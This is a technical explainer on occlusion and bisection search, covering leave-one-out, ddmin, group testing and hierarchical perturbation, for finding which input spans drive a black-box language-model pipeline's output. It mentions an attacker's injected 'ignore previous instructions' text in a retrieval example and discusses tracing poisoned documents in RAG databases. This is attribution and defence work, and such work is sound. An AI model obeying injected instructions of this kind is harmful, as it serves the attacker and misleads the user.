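# Occlusion and bisection search for locating influential input spans in black-box language-model pipelines

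## What is being searched for, and what counts as a test

Occlusion is a way to find which parts of an input a system's output depends on. An investigator deletes or masks part of the input, runs the system again and compares the new output with the old one. Bisection is a faster way to choose what to mask. The investigator splits the input into halves, keeps a half that still produces the output in question, and splits again. Neither technique requires access to the system's internals, so both are useful for products built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a given text), since many companies sell access to a model's outputs but not to the model itself.

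Suppose an employer gives such a product a 200-paragraph staff file and asks how many days of leave a first-year employee gets. The system answers 15, but the right answer is 25. Something in the file probably caused the error, but the employer can see only the file, the question and the answer.

A similar error occurred when Google's AI Overviews, which generates answers to search queries, suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the suggestion to a Reddit joke in the model's input. Anyone reading that input could have picked out the joke. With 200 ordinary paragraphs, many of them about leave, reading is an unreliable way to find the cause, because a paragraph that looks responsible may have had no effect.

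### Spans, tests and notation

A *span* is a contiguous piece of the input that the search treats as one unit, such as a word, a sentence, a paragraph or a document. A *black-box pipeline* is a system built on a language model that an investigator can run and observe without access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or activations (the intermediate values of a run). The search can cover only part of the input. The question and the standing instructions usually stay the same in every run, and *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction.

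Let n be the number of spans, N the full set of them, and S the subset that stays in the input while the mask covers the rest. The function f(S) equals 1 if the behaviour under investigation occurs with this masked input, and 0 otherwise. A *test* determines f(S) for one choice of S. It may take several runs of the pipeline, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

For the staff file, n = 200 and f(N) = 1. A search also needs f(∅) = 0, meaning that the error disappears when all 200 paragraphs are masked. Both conditions come from software testing. Zeller's manuscript *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, published as *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002), starts from them. The second condition is worth testing separately because if the model answers "15" without the file, the file isn't needed to explain the error, and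 a search for the smallest responsible set would correctly return the empty set.

Zeller allows a test to have three outcomes. The failure occurred, it did not occur, or the run was unresolved, for example because the shortened input is no longer a valid program. Runs of a language-model pipeline can also be unresolved, for example when the reply is empty. Under f, these runs count as 0 because the behaviour did not occur.

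### What a search can return

Suppose three paragraphs of the staff file can contribute to the wrong answer. Paragraph 88 is an old memo that gives first-year staff 15 days, and it produces the error by itself. Paragraph 40 puts first-year staff in grade A, and paragraph 163 is an outdated table that gives grade A 15 days. Paragraphs 40 and 163 produce the error together, but neither does alone.

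- A *sufficient set* produces the behaviour with everything else masked: f(S) = 1. {88} is sufficient, and so is {40, 163}.
- A *necessary set* is a set of spans whose joint removal from the full input stops the behaviour: f(N \ S) = 0. {88} is not necessary, because 40 and 163 are still there. {40, 88} is.
- A sufficient set is *1-minimal* if it loses the behaviour whichever single span the investigator removes: f(S \ {i}) = 0 for every i in S. {40, 163} qualifies. {40, 88} does not, because 40 can go.
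- *Coverage* is the share of all contributing spans that the search returns. A search that stops at {88} has found one of three.
- *Minimality* is the absence of removable spans from what the search returns. {40, 88, 163} has full coverage and is not minimal.
- A behaviour is *monotone* if, once a set of spans produces it, it persists when more spans join them: whenever f(S) = 1 and T contains S, f(T) = 1. Add a notice withdrawing the memo as paragraph 120, and the error may stop being monotone: {88} produces it, {88, 120} perhaps not.

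The file also shows *redundancy*, meaning that two separate sets of spans each produce the behaviour alone. With redundancy, a set can be minimal without giving full coverage. A search for one 1-minimal set can correctly return {88}, but an employer who then deletes the memo will get the same wrong answer again. One small set is enough for an engineer who wants to reproduce a fault, but someone cleaning a file needs all of them.

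We look for a 1-minimal set instead of the smallest sufficient set because finding the smallest takes too many tests. As Zeller points out, finding it from tests alone means going through the 2ⁿ subsets of N, which is about 10⁶⁰ for 200 paragraphs. Even confirming that no proper subset of a given S would suffice takes 2^|S| − 2 tests, where |S| is the number of spans in S. Confirming 1-minimality takes only |S| tests, and ddmin, the delta-debugging algorithm built on halving, guarantees a 1-minimal result.

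A 1-minimal set is not necessarily the smallest one that works. {40, 163} is 1-minimal, although {88} is smaller. A 1-minimal set can also contain a pair of useless spans, such as an opening and a closing tag in a web page, where removing either one breaks the page but removing both does no harm. Monotonicity would rule out this second case, because if the behaviour survived the removal of both tags, it would also have to survive the removal of one.

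Monotonicity also saves tests, because if a set fails to produce the behaviour, none of its subsets need to be tested. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) treats monotonicity as a standard assumption of delta debugging but notes that it does not always hold in practice, even for ordinary programs. There is less reason to expect it of text, where one sentence can correct or qualify another.

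One way to avoid the assumption is to require a stricter condition. Rorseth and colleagues define a "retention rule", which holds for S only if f(T) = 1 for *every* T that contains S. Checking a rule about one document out of three by brute force takes four tests. For one paragraph out of 200, it takes 2¹⁹⁹, so a practical search has to skip nearly all of them and justify skipping them.

### Leave-one-out

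The simplest search, *leave-one-out*, masks one span at a time, keeps the other n − 1, and flags span i if f(N \ {i}) = 0. It takes n tests, plus the original run on the full input. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) counts the same way, with one model run per span and one for the whole context. If a single paragraph were responsible for the leave error, and the error were monotone, halving would find that paragraph in at most eight rounds of two tests each, while leave-one-out would take 200 tests.

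More seriously, it detects only necessary sets of size one. The staff file has none, so all 200 tests come out as 1, and the employer learns nothing about paragraphs 40, 88 and 163.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks when the second season of the series *Andor* comes out. One text in the context states the date, and another is an attacker's instruction to ignore previous instructions and output that date. Removing either text alone doesn't change the answer, so leave-one-out can give the attacker's text a score close to zero.

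The opposite procedure, which keeps one span and masks all the others, also takes n tests and would find both of those texts. It fails when an answer needs two spans together. If one text states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone supports the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie. In the staff file, this procedure would find the memo but miss the table.

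### Choices that fix what a result means

**Span size.** The staff file has 200 spans if each paragraph is a span. If each sentence is a span, it might have a thousand, and leave-one-out would need five times as many runs. Guarantees also apply only at the chosen span size, so a 1-minimal set of paragraphs can consist mostly of irrelevant sentences. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the divisions already present in the text, from retrieved documents and paragraphs down to phrases and words, and lets the user exclude fixed parts of the prompt.

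On questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared the effect of removing a whole paragraph with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one by one. The two correlated at 0.97. This is encouraging for a search that starts with coarse spans, but it may not hold when a paragraph states the same fact twice. Removing either sentence alone can then have little effect, even though removing the whole paragraph changes the output.

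A rule that turns each output into a 0 or a 1 defines the behaviour under investigation. Rorseth and colleagues leave this rule to the user. In their running example, a medical assistant keeps recommending calcium supplements for fatigue after Covid. A rule could return 1 only for the answer "calcium supplements", but theirs uses a second language model as a judge and returns 1 for any treatment missing from a list of effective ones. If masking a document changes the recommendation from calcium to another ineffective remedy, the first rule counts the error as gone and the second counts it as still present, so the two searches can end at different documents. Investigators often care about properties that need a judge, but Rorseth and colleagues warn that randomness in a judging model can make results hard to reproduce.

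A third option is to measure how probable the original answer remains. The leave-one-out score of Liu and colleagues for span i is

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C \ {i}),

where R is the original response, Q the question and C the context. This picks up shifts too small to change the answer, but it needs a model that reports probabilities, and many services return only text. For those, Monteiro Paes and colleagues score how similar the new output is to the original one. Either number becomes a test once the investigator sets a threshold. Similarity has a drawback for fault-finding: a reworded error can score as a change, and a corrected figure in an otherwise identical sentence as hardly any change at all.

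None of these rules removes the variation between runs. Two single answers may differ by chance, so Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare samples of answers instead.

Many pipelines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever picks the documents that best match the question and the model answers from those rather than from a whole file. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses separate notation for the two steps. D = RET(q, B) is the set of k documents that the retriever picks from a database B for the question q, and GEN(q, D) is the answer.

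A test can mask documents before or after the retriever RET runs. Masking a set T of documents *after* retrieval means computing GEN(q, D \ T), which shortens the retrieved list without adding new documents. RAGE, a tool for explaining RAG answers (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024, *RAGE Against the Machine*), works on the retrieved list in this way. Masking *before* retrieval means computing GEN(q, RET(q, B \ T)), so the retriever replaces the masked documents with the next-best ones.

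The difference is large when an attacker has planted many copies of a false claim. Take a database with eight poisoned texts and a retriever that returns five documents, all of them poisoned. Mask those five after retrieval and the false answer should disappear, which makes them look like the whole attack. Mask the same five before retrieval and the remaining three can move up and produce the false answer again. For this reason the goal that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, set themselves is in effect a necessary set over the whole database: texts whose removal stops the false answer even after a fresh retrieval. (Their system has a language model judge each retrieved text, so it is not itself an occlusion method.)

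Masking before retrieval undermines monotonicity. Restoring a document to the database can push the one causing the behaviour out of the top k, so the behaviour vanishes because a span was *added*. Cutting sentences from a document can also drop it below rank k, and *CREDENCE* (2023) describes a search for the fewest sentences whose removal does this. In a pipeline, a test meant to mask one such sentence would remove the entire document from the retrieved set. An investigator who wants to know which of the retrieved documents led to a particular answer should therefore mask after retrieval. Masking before retrieval is suited to checking whether the database is clean.

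### Dependence and use

If f(N) = 1, f(N \ {i}) = 0, and repeated runs agree, then the output depends causally on span i for that pipeline, input and mask. The investigator could not have established this by reading the file, but still cannot determine from these runs what the model did with the span.

Tao and Xue give an example from ordinary software. An eight-line program should end by printing "Line 7" but prints "Line 10" instead. Delta debugging reduces it to the faulty print statement and the program's opening line, which has nothing to do with the mistake but is needed for the program to compile. A search over a prompt can likewise return a heading or an instruction that only keeps the input coherent.

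Position is another possible reason. In one demonstration of RAGE, a model asked to name the best of three tennis players answered Roger Federer. Moving the first document to second place changed the answer to Novak Djokovic, although no text was removed. Deleting a document moves every later document up, so some of the apparent effect of its content may come from this change in position. Replacing the document is a partial remedy because it keeps the number of documents constant. *CUE-R* (2026) compares removing a retrieved passage with replacing and duplicating it.

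The hardest case is a fact that the model already knows. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed a value, typically a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that reports the false date took it from the passages, while one that repeats the original date answered from memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. These rates are approximate, since one model's rose from 4.6% to 16.3% as the false date moved further from the true one.

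They then checked whether leave-one-out scores could tell the two kinds of claim apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the scores reached between 0.541 and 0.667, depending on the model. A plausible reason is that the model's memory is another sufficient set, which masking the input cannot remove. When the date is in both the passage and the model's weights, the model may still give it after the passage is deleted, even if it had been copying from the passage.

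## A crashing browser: how halving became delta debugging

In July 1999 the developers of Mozilla, an open-source web browser, had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified. They asked volunteers to cut each report down to the smallest web page that still showed the fault. Hildebrandt and Zeller automated this work in 2000 with the ddmin algorithm, described in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*. It belongs to a family of methods called delta debugging, which the online chapter *Delta Debugging* traces to a 1999 paper by Zeller about programs that worked yesterday but fail today.

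In one of the reports, the browser crashed when a user printed the search page of Mozilla's bug database. The cause could lie in the user's actions or in the page's contents. Hildebrandt and Zeller recorded 95 mouse and keyboard actions and searched those first. After 82 tests, three actions were left: opening the print dialog with Alt and P, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. The page margins and file name, which the user had included in the report, made no difference.

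The page itself had 896 lines and 39,094 characters. With each line as a span, the search took 57 tests to arrive at a single one:

`<SELECT NAME="priority" MULTIPLE SIZE=7>`

This tag opens a selection menu. A second search, with each character as a span, shortened the tag to `<SELECT>` in 26 tests. The paper's headline figure of 139 tests in 35 minutes on a 500 MHz computer includes the 82 tests on actions and the 57 on lines, but not the 26 on characters.

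The page had several `SELECT` tags, and the search returned one of them. In the 2002 journal version, Zeller and Hildebrandt note that a programmer can rerun the search on the rest of the input, but they expect the programmer to fix the first cause and then check whether the failure persists. That is sensible for a browser, where one code change may well fix the crash for every menu on the page. It is less helpful for the staff file, where deleting the old memo leaves the outdated table in place.

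### Plain bisection and where it stops

If one span among 1,024 is responsible, plain bisection cuts the candidates to 512, then 256, and so on until one is left after ten halvings. This takes at most 20 tests, two for each halving. If the investigator is sure that exactly one span is responsible, ten tests are enough, because if the first half doesn't produce the behaviour, the span must be in the second.

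On the 200-paragraph staff file, bisection would find the memo in paragraph 88, since paragraphs 1 to 100 produce the wrong answer by themselves, and so does every smaller half that includes the memo. If the employer deleted the memo and searched again, the remaining cause would be paragraphs 40 and 163 together. Paragraph 40 is in the first half of the file and paragraph 163 is in the second, so neither half would produce the error by itself, and plain bisection could not narrow the search.

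The Fuzzing Book's *Reducing Failure-Inducing Inputs* gives a small software example of the same problem. A program fails when its input has an opening parenthesis followed by a closing one. The failing input is a random string of 97 characters. Neither half makes the program fail, but removing the first quarter leaves a string that does.

### The ddmin algorithm

ddmin can continue because it removes a small block from the input instead of keeping only a half. Let C be the set of spans still under consideration, and let g be the number of blocks the search divides C into. At the start, C = N and g = 2.

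1. Divide C into g blocks of roughly equal size.
2. Test each block alone. If a block produces the behaviour, make it the new C, set g = 2 and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise test each block's complement, meaning C without that block. If a complement produces the behaviour, make it the new C, reduce g by one (but not below 2) and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, if some block still has more than one span, double g, up to the number of spans in C, and return to step 1.
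5. If every block is a single span, stop and return C.

Step 3 reduces g by one so that the surviving blocks keep their boundaries. The search can then look up many of the next test results instead of rerunning the tests. If g went back to 2 after every success, the search would have to split the input down to small blocks again each time.

The result is 1-minimal because the search can stop only after it has removed each remaining span individually and seen the behaviour disappear each time. This argument doesn't require monotonicity, but it does require repeated tests to give the same result.

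Take a text of eight sentences in which the behaviour occurs exactly when sentences 3 and 6 are both present. Counting a repeated test only once, and leaving out the initial checks of the full and the empty text, the run goes like this:

| Test | Sentences kept | f | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0 | Use four blocks of two |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 0 | |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 0 | |
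| 5 | 5, 6 | 0 | |
| 6 | 7, 8 | 0 | Try complements |
| 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1 | Drop 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 0 | |
| 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | Drop 7 and 8, then use single sentences |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | |
| 11 | 4 | 0 | |
| 12 | 5 | 0 | |
| 13 | 6 | 0 | Try complements |
| 14 | 4, 5, 6 | 0 | |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | 1 | Drop 4 |
| 16 | 3, 6 | 1 | Drop 5 and stop |

Leave-one-out finds the same two sentences in eight tests. Removing sentence 3 or sentence 6 stops the behaviour, and removing any other sentence doesn't.

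Part of the difference comes from step 2, which tests each block alone. Such a test succeeds only if the block contains everything the behaviour needs, which is unlikely when the needed sentences are far apart. The Fuzzing Book has a version of ddmin that tests only complements. On the eight sentences it would take 12 tests, still more than eight.

Hildebrandt and Zeller give two examples with eight items each. Bisection finds a single responsible item in five tests, but ddmin takes 19 when three items are necessary. So for a short input, halving already needs more tests than leave-one-out when two spans matter.

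### What the search costs

The best case for ddmin is a single responsible span that produces the behaviour regardless of which other spans are present. The algorithm then reduces to bisection and takes at most 2 log₂ n tests.

The worst case has two phases. In the first, no test shows the behaviour until the blocks are single spans, which takes about 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2n ≈ 4n tests. In the second, only the last complement tested shows the behaviour each time, so the search goes through all the remaining spans to remove one. This adds n² − n tests, for a total of n² + 3n. With 200 paragraphs, that is 40,600 tests, compared with 200 for leave-one-out.

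Zeller and Hildebrandt saw both extremes when they fed random characters to Unix programs. A plotting tool, CRTPLOT, crashed on an input of a million characters, and 24 tests reduced it to one. FLEX, a program that generates text scanners, also crashed on a million characters, but the search could reduce that input only to 2,121. It reached 2,122 characters after 494 tests, then took more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more. Even when the end of a search goes well, it takes many tests, because confirming 1-minimality requires one for every surviving span.

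The Mozilla searches also fit this pattern. Finding one line out of 896 took 57 tests, about a sixteenth of what leave-one-out would take. Finding the eight characters of `<SELECT>` in a 40-character line took 26 tests, about two thirds of what leave-one-out would take. Halving takes fewer tests than leave-one-out when only a few of the n spans are responsible, but the investigator usually doesn't know the number in advance.

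The leave-one-out tests don't depend on each other, so an investigator can run them all at once. Each round of ddmin depends on the results of the previous one. If the pipeline is slow and many copies can run in parallel, ddmin can take longer than leave-one-out even when it needs fewer tests.

### Group testing and the lower bound

Is there a cleverer way of choosing the tests that avoids these costs? A counting argument limits how much any method can save. Suppose that exactly k of n spans are responsible. There are (n choose k) possible answers, and t tests with two outcomes each can distinguish at most 2ᵗ of them. A method that always finds the right set therefore needs at least

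log₂ (n choose k)

tests in the worst case. For n = 200 and k = 5 there are 2,535,650,040 possible sets, and the logarithm is about 31.2. For the eight sentences and k = 2 it is about 4.8, so five tests is the floor, and ddmin took 16.

*Group testing* is the study of how to find a few positive items by testing items in groups. In the standard example, a laboratory mixes several blood samples and tests the mixture, which is positive if at least one person in the group has the infection.

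Span search turns into this problem under two of the assumptions that Tao and Xue list for delta debugging, monotonicity and *unambiguity*. Unambiguity means that if two sets both produce the behaviour, the spans they have in common also produce it. Together, the assumptions imply that there is a single set K of needed spans and the behaviour occurs exactly when all of them are present. Masking a group of spans in the full input then stops the behaviour exactly when the group contains a member of K, just as a mixed sample is positive exactly when it contains an infected one. The original staff file violates unambiguity, because {88} and {40, 163} both produce the error but have no members in common.

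*Adaptive Group Testing on Networks with Community Structure* (2021) gives a guarantee for *repeated binary splitting*, which finds one positive item by halving, sets it aside and starts again. The method takes at most k⌈log₂ n⌉ + k + 1 tests to find k positives among n items, even if k is unknown at the start. For five responsible spans out of 200, the limit is 46 tests, not far above the floor of 32 and well below the 200 that leave-one-out needs. For two out of eight, the limit is nine, one more than leave-one-out.

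The advantage disappears as k grows. With 22 responsible spans out of 200, the guaranteed maximum rises to 199 tests. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020), which applies group testing to program faults, recommends testing items individually when k reaches about n / log n, or about 26 of 200 spans. *Group Testing* (2019), a survey, finds no gain over individual tests when a large enough fraction of items are positive.

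Repeated splitting wastes some tests because each search begins with a large group, which almost certainly contains a positive item. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) describes this weakness and Hwang's remedy, generalized binary splitting. If five responsible spans are scattered at random among 200, a group of 100 contains at least one of them 97% of the time, so testing it reveals little. Hwang's method would start with a group of 32, which contains one about 59% of the time. However, the investigator needs a rough idea of k, the number of responsible spans, to choose that size.

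Finding just one influential span can take even fewer tests. Zeller and Hildebrandt call this *isolation*. Their algorithm, dd, keeps two sets of spans, a smaller one without the behaviour and a larger one with it. It repeatedly tests a set in between, which replaces the smaller set if the behaviour is absent and the larger set if it is present, until the two differ by a single span. On the eight sentences, dd could test sentences 1–4 (no behaviour), 1–6 (behaviour) and 1–5 (no behaviour). Adding sentence 6 to the first five therefore produces the behaviour.

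That took three tests, but it gives no information about sentence 3. If the test always returns 0 or 1, isolation takes at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ tests. It doesn't need monotonicity, because the result always switches from 0 to 1 somewhere between the two sets. On the Mozilla line, isolation took seven tests instead of 26 and returned the first `<` of the tag. An investigator has to read this result together with the text present in the last two tests, and that text can be long.

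### When adding text stops the behaviour

Non-monotone behaviour can cause ddmin to return the wrong span. Zeller and Hildebrandt describe a program that fails when an HTML tag opens and never closes. On the input `<A></A><B>`, the failure comes from `<B>`. But ddmin may split the input into `<A>` and `</A><B>`, find that `<A>` alone fails, and return it. That result is sufficient and 1-minimal, but it didn't cause the original failure, because `</A>` closed the first tag in the full input.

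Official documents contain many passages that work like a closing tag. Suppose paragraph 120 of the staff file withdraws the memo in paragraph 88, so the memo no longer affects the model's output. The error in the full file then comes from paragraphs 40 and 163. The first test keeps paragraphs 1 to 100, which include the memo but not its withdrawal, so the error occurs. The search goes on to return {88}, and the employer deletes a memo that did not cause the error in the full file.

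If the employer deletes the memo from the full file and tests again, the error persists, so the memo is not necessary. But the error would also persist if the memo were one of two redundant causes, so this test cannot distinguish the two situations. Masking paragraphs 40 and 163 while keeping everything else would distinguish them, because the error then disappears only if the withdrawal is effective. But the employer would first have to find those two paragraphs.

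Zeller and Hildebrandt suggest a stricter test as a possible remedy. In their experiments with random input, the text formatter NROFF crashed on 1,000 characters, and ddmin reduced these to two. When the test also required the crash to happen at the same place in the program, 60 characters remained, because the two characters had caused a different crash. Stricter tests need more runs, in this case 3,547 instead of 55. For the staff file, the rule could require the system to give the same number and the same reason for it, although a model's stated reason may not be the real one.

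In other cases the search gets stuck on a set that is much too large. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces ddmin on an eight-line Python program whose last line causes a crash using a variable c. Line 5 sets c to 3, and line 7 sets it again after a calculation that depends on lines 1 to 4 and line 6. From the code, lines 5 and 8 should be enough for the crash, but ddmin runs 30 tests and removes only line 5. With line 5 gone, removing any other line before line 8 breaks the calculation, so the other seven lines stay.

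The Mozilla case probably involves some non-monotonicity too. One line of HTML was enough to crash the browser. If every set containing that line had also crashed it, the best-case bound would have applied and the search would have taken at most about 20 tests, but it took 57.

### Cutting along the structure of the input

Many tests in these searches fail because they cut the input in the wrong place. The Fuzzing Book runs ddmin on the expression `1 + (2 * 3)` with a program that accepts only valid arithmetic and fails on parentheses. All 20 shortened versions are invalid, so the search returns the expression unchanged. The chapter fixes this by parsing the expression into a tree and replacing parts of the tree with smaller parts of the same kind, which can reduce the expression to `(2 * 3)`.

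*Hierarchical delta debugging* (HDD) also uses a tree. *Semantics-based Automated Web Testing* (2015) describes the method as parsing the input into a hierarchy and applying delta debugging at each level, so that the shortened inputs remain valid. If the search discards a branch near the top, it doesn't have to test anything inside it. The Mozilla search did something similar by hand, reducing the page first by lines and then by characters.

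HDD needs to know the structure, and each file format has its own. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) deals with this by having a language model write a reducer for the format in question. Kumbhakern and Gopinath (2026), in *AutoDiDact*, instead infer the structure from the same yes-or-no tests that the reduction uses. Their tool, AutoDiDact, looks for two things:

- A *neutral word* is a piece of text, typically a space, that leaves the failure intact when inserted between units but not inside them. Trying it at different positions shows where the units begin and end.
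- A *delimiter pair* is two units, such as an opening and a closing bracket, that the tool can add or remove together without losing the failure, but not separately.

The tool then applies HDD to the resulting tree. It can remove a pair of brackets with or without their contents, which helps eliminate the useless pairs that a 1-minimal result can otherwise contain.

Kumbhakern and Gopinath show how much each kind of knowledge helps in reducing a 49-character piece of C code that crashes a simulated compiler by calling a certain function. They use a variant of ddmin that goes through the input in smaller and smaller chunks, down to single units. Working on single characters, it made 111 tests, 103 of them on code that did not compile, and left 36 characters. Given the boundaries of words and symbols, it made 58 tests and left 34 characters. Given the bracket pairs as well, it made 47 tests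 and left 25 characters. Another 15 tests, which shortened every occurrence of a variable name at once, reduced the code to 17 characters.

Those figures apply only when the structure is already known. Finding the neutral word in this example took 289 tests, more than twice as many as the whole character-level search.

The inference helps most on larger inputs. Kumbhakern and Gopinath tried 125 inputs in 18 groups of formats and found a neutral word in 75 of them. On those 75, AutoDiDact's results were 83% smaller on average than those of the character-level search, with 37% fewer tests. For inputs of at least 10 KiB, the results were 98% smaller, with 87% fewer tests. Below 1 KiB, the results were still 30% smaller, but the search took 1.79 times as many tests. In the most striking case, a C program of 95.4 KiB, the character-level search stopped at 45,061 characters after 232,803 tests,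 while AutoDiDact reached 151 characters after 3,023.

Sentences and paragraphs in ordinary prose are easy to identify without tests, so a document search would save less from the first kind of inference. Pairs are harder to see in prose, because a definition and the clause that uses it can be far apart, with no punctuation linking them.

### Learning from earlier tests

In their 2025 retrospective on delta debugging, Zeller and Hildebrandt describe program inputs as its most popular application, and many later improvements come from that area. One line of work keeps the same spans and uses earlier results to choose the next test.

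*Probabilistic delta debugging* (ProbDD) gives each span i a probability pᵢ that the behaviour needs it. It sorts the spans from the lowest probability to the highest and tries to delete the first s of them, choosing s to maximize the expected number of spans removed:

E(s) = s × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₛ).

If the behaviour persists, the algorithm leaves those spans out for good. If it disappears, at least one of them was needed, and the algorithm raises each of their probabilities by dividing it by 1 − (1 − p₁) … (1 − pₛ). For example, if every span starts at 0.15, the best choice is to delete six at once. If that fails, the six probabilities rise to about 0.24, and the algorithm moves on to spans it has not tried. If deleting a single span makes the behaviour disappear, that span's probability becomes 1, and the algorithm never tries deleting it again.

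Zhang and colleagues studied why ProbDD is faster than ddmin and found that its probabilities mostly count how often the search has tried a span, because they rise by a factor of about 1.58 with each round of failures. A simpler version with plain counters performed as well on 76 benchmarks. According to their analysis, the speed comes from skipping two kinds of test that rarely succeed: keeping one small block alone, and trying a deletion that has already failed. The version of ddmin in The Fuzzing Book skips the first kind, which alone saved four of 16 tests on the eight sentences.

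ProbDD gains its speed at the risk of returning a result that is not 1-minimal. A span that cannot be removed early on may become removable after other deletions, but by then the algorithm has stopped testing it. This can happen only if the behaviour is not monotone, because under monotonicity a span that is necessary in a larger set remains necessary in every smaller one.

Tao and Xue's method estimates how far it can rely on monotonicity to skip the subsets of a set that has already failed. It keeps a running score of how consistently the results so far have agreed with monotonicity, and the higher the score, the more likely it is to skip such a subset. Adding the method to CHISEL, another reducer based on ddmin, cut processing time by 59.2%. The method was also 22.0% faster than ProbDD, and the final programs were slightly smaller in both comparisons. These results are for programs. The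 savings would be smaller on text where one passage often cancels another, because the score would stay low.

The tests can also be useful after the search ends. *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2026) collects the shortened inputs that ddmin tried and compares which program statements ran in the failing and passing cases. Statements associated with failure rank higher. The method needs only one failing input, but its accuracy drops when ddmin produces a lopsided collection of tests.

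This bookkeeping depends on each test giving the same result every time it is run. If a test returns 0 but would have returned 1 on another run, the stored 0 can rule out the right spans for the rest of the search. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses this problem for systems that combine software with machinery. In a case study with the company Orona, its modified algorithm reduced the inputs further than conventional delta debugging did, and the reduced inputs reproduced the failure more reliably than the original input.

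## Masking text from coarse to fine: hierarchical perturbation and MExGen

ddmin reduces every run to a yes or a no, which suits a browser that either crashes or doesn't. A language model's answer can also shift part of the way. Masking one paragraph of the staff file might lower the probability of "15 days" from 0.9 to 0.6, while masking another might lower it to 0.1. Two tools, hierarchical perturbation and MExGen, preserve this difference. Both score spans by how far the output moves when they are missing, and both begin with large spans and look inside only the ones that score high.

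Scoring by masking is older than language models. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed scoring an input attribute by how much the predicted probability drops without it. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus slid a patch of fixed size across an image and recorded how a classifier's output changed at each position, which gave a heat map of the regions the classifier relied on. The right patch size depends on the size of the important features. As Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison point out in *Believe The HiPe* (2021), nobody knows that size in advance, so the procedure may need repeating with several patch sizes. A later method, RISE, used random masks instead, with 8,000 per image in its published setting.

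### Hierarchical perturbation

Cooper and colleagues designed hierarchical perturbation, or HiPe, to avoid most of these runs. On an image 256 pixels square, it works like this:

1. Lay an 8 × 8 grid over the image. Replace each block of 2 × 2 cells in turn with its average colour and record how far the model's confidence drops. The blocks overlap, so a feature on the border of one block lies inside another. This takes 49 masks.
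2. Add each drop to a map of the image, at the place the block covered. Count increases in confidence as zero.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the lowest and the highest value on the map.
4. Halve the size of the cells and repeat, but only for blocks that reach the threshold. Stop at a minimum block size or when no block qualifies.

HiPe took about one second per image, while RISE took 24 to 26 seconds. HiPe was slightly less accurate. On one standard image collection, its highest-scoring point fell on the right object 54.6% of the time, compared with 55.6% for RISE. On another, the rates were 85.6% for HiPe and 88.9% for RISE.

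*PIZZA* (Rumbelow, 2024) introduced an open-source library that applies the method to prompts for closed language models. A prompt has one dimension instead of two, so the blocks become overlapping chunks of consecutive tokens (words or parts of words). The library also uses the halfway threshold by default.

Suppose a prompt has 512 tokens and the behaviour depends on one eight-token phrase, tokens 297 to 304. Masking any part of the phrase removes the behaviour, and masking anything else has no effect. In a simplified version of the search, neighbouring chunks overlap by half, each round scores its chunks without reusing earlier scores, and the next round covers only the chunks that changed the output when masked.

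| Chunk length | Chunks tested | Chunks that change the output | Tokens left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3 | 2 | 384 |
| 128 | 5 | 2 | 192 |
| 64 | 5 | 2 | 96 |
| 32 | 5 | 2 | 48 |
| 16 | 5 | 2 | 24 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 10 |

The total is 46 tests, compared with 512 for leave-one-out on single tokens. The phrase consists of exactly the tokens whose two-token chunks each changed the output when masked. HiPe saves fewer tests if the investigator only needs to narrow the text to blocks of eight tokens. It reaches that size after 28 tests, while masking 64 separate blocks once each takes 64.

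Plain bisection could reach the same eight tokens in 12 tests if the phrase produces the behaviour on its own and no cut splits it. HiPe needs neither condition, because it masks a chunk and keeps everything else. For the same reason, it can't detect redundant causes separately, just as leave-one-out can't, although masking a large chunk may remove them all at once. In the staff file, masking paragraphs 1 to 100 removes both the memo in 88 and the grade rule in 40, so the error disappears. Every smaller chunk inside that block contains at most one of the two, so masking it leaves the error in place, and the search can't narrow the cause below a hundred paragraphs.

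A similar problem arises when distant parts of the input jointly affect the output. Cooper and colleagues concede that HiPe misses cases where masking two separate regions together has more effect than the sum of their individual effects, because it masks only one region at a time.

### What the threshold costs

Now suppose the 512-token prompt has a second influential phrase, tokens 65 to 72. Masking the original phrase lowers the score by 0.8, and masking the new one lowers it by 0.3. In the first round, the chunk covering tokens 1 to 256 scores 0.3 and the other two score 0.8. The halfway threshold is 0.55, so the search drops the weaker chunk after a single test and never tests tokens 65 to 72 again. It finishes after 46 tests, having found only the original phrase.

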